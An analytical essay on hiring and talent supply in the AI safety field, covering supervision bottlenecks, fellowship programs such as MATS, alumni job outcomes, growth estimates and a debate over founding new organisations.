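In the spring of 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety programs, gave more specific evidence from their own hiring and from conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They reported that research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs, such as program manager and chief of staff, often drew hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people who met the core requirements. The two organisations were launching a residency to train people for these non-research jobs, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

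Two of those core requirements, strong commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety, explain part of the gap because they rule out most experienced managers from other fields. Kairos and Constellation accept that outsiders can do finance, law and human resources, but argue that a program manager without this background would miss valuable opportunities. MATS hires only 2 to 3 percent of applicants for its operations jobs, and Kidd doesn't think good operations staff are hard to find. He does think people with both research experience and skill at managing people are scarce. An employer that split research and people management into separate roles, as DeepMind does, would have more candidates for each.

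### When nobody has time to supervise

A shortage of supervisors also affects whom employers are willing to hire. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about hiring. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews and wrote the report on them, describes it as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research.

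Teichman found that technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can take on only so many junior ones before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore looked for people who could set their own research direction and be useful immediately. They couldn't risk a bad hire, so they gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate themselves or to the word of a trusted colleague who had. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

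This shortage can sustain itself. If employers hire only people who need little supervision, fewer junior researchers get the experience that would let them supervise others later.

Most of the remedies the organisations proposed would help them choose people rather than supervise them. They wanted each fellow's mentor to complete a standard evaluation of research taste, speed, communication and independence, because academic references are so uniformly positive that they reveal little. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer, since three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Such a short trial is even less likely than a three-month one to show whether someone can work alone, though it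 may show whether they can work in a particular team.

Other proposals would reduce the help new employees need. Fellows could practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies, or spend time in congressional offices and government agencies if they plan to work on policy. They could learn more about forecasting and the economics of computing, so they can judge for themselves which risks a research agenda addresses.

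None of these proposals directly trains supervisors, though the report calls for developing people who can eventually mentor others. Fellowships could develop more of these people by giving researchers short contracts as research managers. Someone who manages five groups for three months sees five mentors at work, which would take more than a year as a fellow. They would make no progress on their own research during those three months.

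### How automation may change demand

AI systems are taking over much of the coding and experimental work that Iterators do. Employers told Teichman that senior engineers got much more out of these systems than junior engineers, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody had to rewrite. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste and strategic judgement.

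This fits their expectation that Connectors would become more valuable. Asked in the comments how the 2024 study had held up, Teichman said labs still wanted Iterators but were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste".

In January 2026, however, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Amplifiers would probably be the type most in demand within a year or two. He argued that as AI lowers the technical skill needed to contribute, the ability to manage people and AI systems becomes the limit. Two months earlier, he had also written that there might be "a surge in Connectors", because AI agents could make their theoretical ideas easier to test.

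Both types can become more valuable, but which gains more depends on what employers do with the labour they save. Suppose a team has one Connector, one Amplifier and ten Iterators, and AI lets two Iterators do the work of ten. If the team shrinks to two Iterators, the Amplifier has only two people to manage. If it keeps all ten, it needs as much management as before, and it can run five times as many experiments, so it needs many more ideas worth testing. Kidd's forecast is therefore most plausible if organisations keep growing, or if managing AI agents takes much the same skills as managing people. The case for Connectors depends on people staying better than AI at choosing research questions, and that advantage will shrink as AI systems get better at choosing experiments.

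Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. Kairos and Constellation reported difficulty filling management jobs, which fits Kidd's forecast, as does the new MATS track for founders and field-builders. But in November Anthropic was recruiting professors, technical founders and senior engineers for residencies of six weeks to six months, at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. It explained that the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research.

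Anthropic didn't require residents to have a background in machine learning. In 2024 yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside the field, because learning to reason about AI safety takes so long. Anthropic is betting that people who have led research elsewhere can learn quickly enough, though its own researchers will outline the residents' first problems. Each resident also gets an Anthropic mentor, so even bringing in experienced leaders takes up time that mentors could spend supervising someone else.

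## Whether training has outrun the supply of jobs

If experienced people have little time to supervise, training programs can produce new researchers faster than anyone can employ them. Critics were raising this objection by 2023. In its post on "mass movement building", MATS stated it as a claim that there weren't enough jobs or funding for all of its alumni, and gave four replies.

Three alumni had started teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. MATS also expected growing interest in AI to bring in new employers and funders, and wanted competent safety researchers to be there early. It said two months was sometimes too short to tell who was promising, so it offered a four-month extension. MATS thought the programme probably helped people progress faster in ways that immediate hiring wouldn't show. It also counted alumni who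 went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more relevant work there or picked up skills for a later safety job. That may be fair to the individuals, but it makes the objection hard to test, since someone who fails to find a safety job and returns to a software company could still count as a success.

### Counting the surplus

Marius Hobbhahn, who had founded Apollo soon after doing MATS, guessed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that there were 2 to 20 times as many talented people as places for them. The low figure counts only people who could contribute within a month of starting a job. The high one includes those who could contribute within six months if they had decent mentorship, so the range depends largely on how much help newcomers get.

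Hobbhahn admitted that he had no solid method. He relied on Apollo's first hiring round and on the people he had seen employers and training programs reject, and he couldn't publish the numbers. He also wanted at least half of MATS fellows to find work immediately after the program, and wrote that the field wasn't close to that.

By 2025 the complaint was less about the number of trainees than about the kind of trainee. Chris Clay argued in August that the field was training researchers when it more badly needed managers, policy experts and communicators. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships but knew of only three for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those three accepted more than 2 percent of applicants. Because he counted programs rather than jobs, his argument doesn't show that research jobs are scarce. He also imagined an employer preferring a former fellow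 to an experienced manager with a business degree, and considered this a bias. Clay said he changed his mind after someone who had done a lot of hiring replied that they would also prefer the former fellow, because they could teach a researcher to manage people but couldn't teach the manager enough to set technical priorities.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, based on a count that was still unpublished at the time. That is three to four times as many people as had taken part in MATS in total by August. If the field has around a thousand people and grows by 25 percent a year, it adds about 250 jobs a year, or one for every eight to ten graduates.

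This ratio exaggerates the problem. Some graduates already have jobs or go back to finish a degree, some do two fellowships, and existing posts open up when people leave. But even if only a quarter of the graduates looked for a job in the field, at least 500 people would be competing for those 250 new posts.

### Empty posts and people without work

Employers nevertheless say they can't find people. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Kidd in January 2026 that he kept hearing both stories, and Kidd answered that there will always be jobs in AI safety for the best people. Hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and a clear need, but that applicants "are not at our bar". By this they mean that a new hire must justify the extra management and, preferably, be able to manage others before long. People who have done only moderate retraining often don't meet that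 standard. MATS heard much the same in its interviews with employers in late 2025.

Suppose a research group has three senior people who can each supervise four juniors, and it already employs 12 juniors. A donor then funds five more posts. Among 200 applicants, 30 would do good work under supervision and one could work alone from the first week. The group hires that one person and leaves four posts empty, while the 30 others keep looking. If the new hire proves able to supervise four juniors, the group can fill the remaining posts.

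The group is limited by its absorption capacity, the number of new researchers it can both pay and supervise in a given period. In an earlier comment, Kidd said that without MATS, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organisations would "still struggle to scale even with extra cash".

Hobbhahn thought employers were partly to blame. He wrote that companies in most industries treat the first few months, when new staff contribute little, as an investment. Safety organisations could insist on people who were useful from the first day, which he thought was comfortable for them but a bad sign for the field. He has a point, because a bar set by employers who can pick from hundreds of applicants isn't a fixed measure of who could do the work. But a small nonprofit that spends six months training someone may then lose them to an AI company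 that pays far more, so it has less reason to make the investment.

As evidence that jobs exist, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, while the research nonprofit FAR.AI and MATS itself were doubling. These are some of the fastest-growing employers, and their growth is much faster than his estimate of 25 percent for the number of working researchers overall. Both can be true if the fast growers are a small part of the field. For example, if teams totaling 100 people in a field of 1,000 tripled, they would add 200 posts, and the other 900 posts would need to grow by only about 6 percent to bring the total to 1,250. Someone who didn't get into one of the fast-growing teams would then find very few openings elsewhere.

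### Applications and working researchers

Kidd's estimate comes from *AI safety undervalues founders*, where he compares three growth rates. Compounded, they give the following multiples.

| | Growth per year | After 3 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to mentor at MATS | 2.2× | 10.6× | 549× |
| Applications to be a MATS fellow | 1.8× | 5.8× | 110× |
| Working researchers | 1.25× | 2.0× | 6.0× |

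After three years there would be three times as many fellow applications per working researcher as at the start. Sixfold growth over eight years falls short of Kidd's aim of 10 to 100 times, but it isn't far from the lower end. Growing tenfold in eight years takes 33 percent a year, and at 25 percent the field would get there in a little over ten years. Growing a hundredfold in eight years takes 78 percent a year, which is much further from 25 percent.

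Kidd warned that the post was less well substantiated than he would like, and the evidence for the three rates is mixed. Mentor applications grew 2.4 times between summer 2025 and summer 2026, which fits his figure, but fellow applications don't fit the rate he gave. Kidd wrote that SPAR, a remote part-time program, had taken about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. That puts the summer 2025 MATS cohort at about 100, so at the 4.3 percent acceptance rate he gave, about 2,300 people must have applied. About 2,200 applied for summer 2026. Some people may have applied to another cohort instead, but applications to the summer program seem to have stopped growing.

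The 25 percent annual growth in working researchers may not compound either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which draws partly on data from Kidd, finds that the growth of the non-technical part of the field fits a straight line well, although it sped up around 2023. If the whole field added 250 people a year to its current thousand, it would triple in eight years instead of growing sixfold.

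Applications are a poor measure of how many people programs train. One person can apply to five programs, be rejected by all of them, and apply to them all again six months later. Most applicants never get any training, and the number who do depends on how many places there are. MATS had 90 fellows in summer 2024, according to Kidd, then about 100 in 2025 and 120 in 2026. It grew around 15 percent a year, more slowly than his figure for the field, though the new autumn cohort will raise the yearly total. If training has outrun jobs, other programs probably contributed more than MATS, because they graduate many more people.

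### Where fellows end up

MATS usually answers the jobs objection with its alumni record. The figures cover different groups of people at different times.

| Outcome | Who it covers | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% working on AI safety or security; 10% co-founded an active start-up in the field | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 2025 | MATS's own count |
| 22% doing safety work at for-profit companies | All alumni | November 2025 | Kidd's calculation, 27% of the 80% in safety |
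| About 2% on capabilities at frontier AI companies | All alumni | November 2025 | Kidd's estimate |
| 49% working or interning in alignment; 29% doing independent alignment research; 1% on capabilities | Alumni from before winter 2023-24 | 2024 | Survey with about 70 respondents |
| 61% full-time in AI safety; 17% without a job | Extension cohort of 36 | December 2024 | MATS follow-up within five months |

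The first row comes from the call for applications to the ninth program, in which MATS limited both figures to people who had finished before 2025. In its call for summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80 percent of "alumni" worked directly in the field, but it gave no cutoff date. The newer figure may therefore include recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job.

"Working on AI safety" also covers more than having a job. In the 2024 survey, the 78 percent doing alignment work included 29 percent working independently. Even among the extension cohort, whom MATS had judged worth funding for longer, MATS reported that only 6 percent, about two people, were at technical safety organisations by December 2024. Another 33 percent were doing independent research and 22 percent were pursuing a doctorate. Hobbhahn had called independent research a temporary solution for a small number of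 people, because almost nobody with a family or an established career will take the risk. Many of the cohort may have found posts since, which would help to explain the 80 percent.

The low numbers for capabilities work depend on small samples and on who classifies the jobs. MATS first reported five alumni in capabilities work, then removed two who had finished too late for the survey's scope. Two of the remaining three had answered after the survey's cut-off, which left one in the published statistics. Of the three, two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them also on alignment, and the third was at an incubator working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Because the survey was incomplete, MATS began to trace where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information. This should include more of the people who don't answer surveys, but it isn't always possible to tell from a job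 title whether someone works on safety.

These figures don't measure MATS's own effect. It picks about one applicant in 20, and people that strong might have entered the field without it. As many as 37 percent of one cohort said they would have been doing alignment research that winter anyway. Kidd thinks many rejected applicants are very capable but can't find anything better than independent research, which would make the program's effect large. MATS could test this by following up applicants who only just missed a place and comparing them with fellows.

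The record of MATS is also weak evidence about other programs. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and found that roughly 80 percent were still in AI safety. About a third of the profiles were from MATS, so if the 80 percent that MATS reports for itself is right, the other eight programs must have done about as well on average. But Clay had no formal definition of an AI safety job and judged by eye, and people who have left the field may not list the fellowship. He also classified about 4.5 percent as working at frontier companies outside their safety teams.

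Clay thought all nine programs could lead straight to a job, although 11 percent of their fellows went on to another fellowship. The share was 20 percent at ERA, one of the nine, and 7 percent at MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives reasons to expect lower retention at other programs, especially those that are short or remote or that admit people with little commitment to the field. With more than 2,000 people graduating in one year, much of the 2026 total must come from cohorts that Clay's data doesn't cover.

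### More founders

Kidd's remedy is for more people to start organisations. He argues that AI safety researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisors than founders do, and that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. He also thinks that the people most worried about AI tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, which is a bad temperament for starting a company. He wants career advisers to promote founding, funders to ask for proposals for new organisations, and established figures to introduce founders to investors. He acknowledges a conflict of interest because he is a founder himself.

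About 10 percent of MATS alumni have founded something, and Kidd says he did little to encourage them beyond a short talk in each program. If ten people in a cohort of 100 founded five organisations in pairs, and existing employers hired half of the other 90, each new organisation would have to employ nine people for everyone to have a job. Apollo shows that this can happen. Hobbhahn says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop his research agenda and met his first colleagues.

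New organisations need supervisors too. If a founder supervised four people in her old job and now supervises four others, the field has gained no capacity to absorb newcomers. That capacity grows only if founders, or the people they recruit, were not already supervising elsewhere. Hobbhahn expected this to be common, because he thought that many capable mentors worked at large companies where they mentored few newcomers, and that some fairly junior people would already mentor well.

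Neel Nanda's reply to Kidd's post was much more cautious about founding organisations. He argued that founders must constantly judge what is worth doing without a mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He generally recommends founding only after some experience in the field, and he struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked about Apollo, another commenter named its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it started, but a third pointed out that Nanda meant experience in AI safety.

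Kidd replied that people learn founding, like research, by doing it. When he first asked Nanda to be a mentor, he said, Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience, and he would take that bet again. This is a good argument for trying new mentors, but a new founder lacks the research manager and organisation that a new MATS mentor can rely on. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations. He defended less experienced founders mainly for field-building, advocacy and products, which would create fewer of the research jobs that fellows are looking for.

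Another worry is that founders will build whatever funders and AI companies want. One commenter argued that an ordinary start-up eventually has to satisfy its customers, whereas a safety nonprofit responds to its funders, the AI companies and Bay Area prestige. The commenter also thought the largest funder's views were close to Anthropic's. The commenter expected founders who mainly want to build something large to adapt to these pressures, and so preferred people who start organisations reluctantly, because they see research that needs doing and can't do it all themselves.

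Kidd liked the comment and said that MATS guards against this by choosing mentors and advisors who disagree with one another and by making people declare conflicts of interest. He expected the problem to shrink as the field grew. Those measures may keep MATS open-minded, but they don't change who funds founders after the program ends. Venture capital is another source of money, though another commenter thought it would reward ideas that appeal to investors but do little for safety.

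Habryka thought that young people encouraged to found a safety organisation would by default end up selling AI companies training environments loosely connected to safety, and that this would probably do harm. Kidd knew of two such start-ups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within one or two years.

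Kidd's appeal also covers founders of research organisations, which employ fellows, and of training programs, which mostly add to the number of people looking for work. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving wants more founders of the second kind. She thinks many of the people safety organisations are now hiring could start or help to build field-building organisations, and would achieve more by doing so. Shlegeris told her he didn't know how many of them could. Field-building is attracting money. A September 2026 post listed in *Building the field of AI safety* announced that Kairos had raised $50 million for "talent infrastructure".

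Founders of research organisations have had a harder time raising money. Replying to Hobbhahn in 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) working mainly on technical safety research grants. She added that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's training. Funders have hired since then, but according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* there are still only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, too few for the work. One of them has to find time to assess each new organisation before it can hire anyone.
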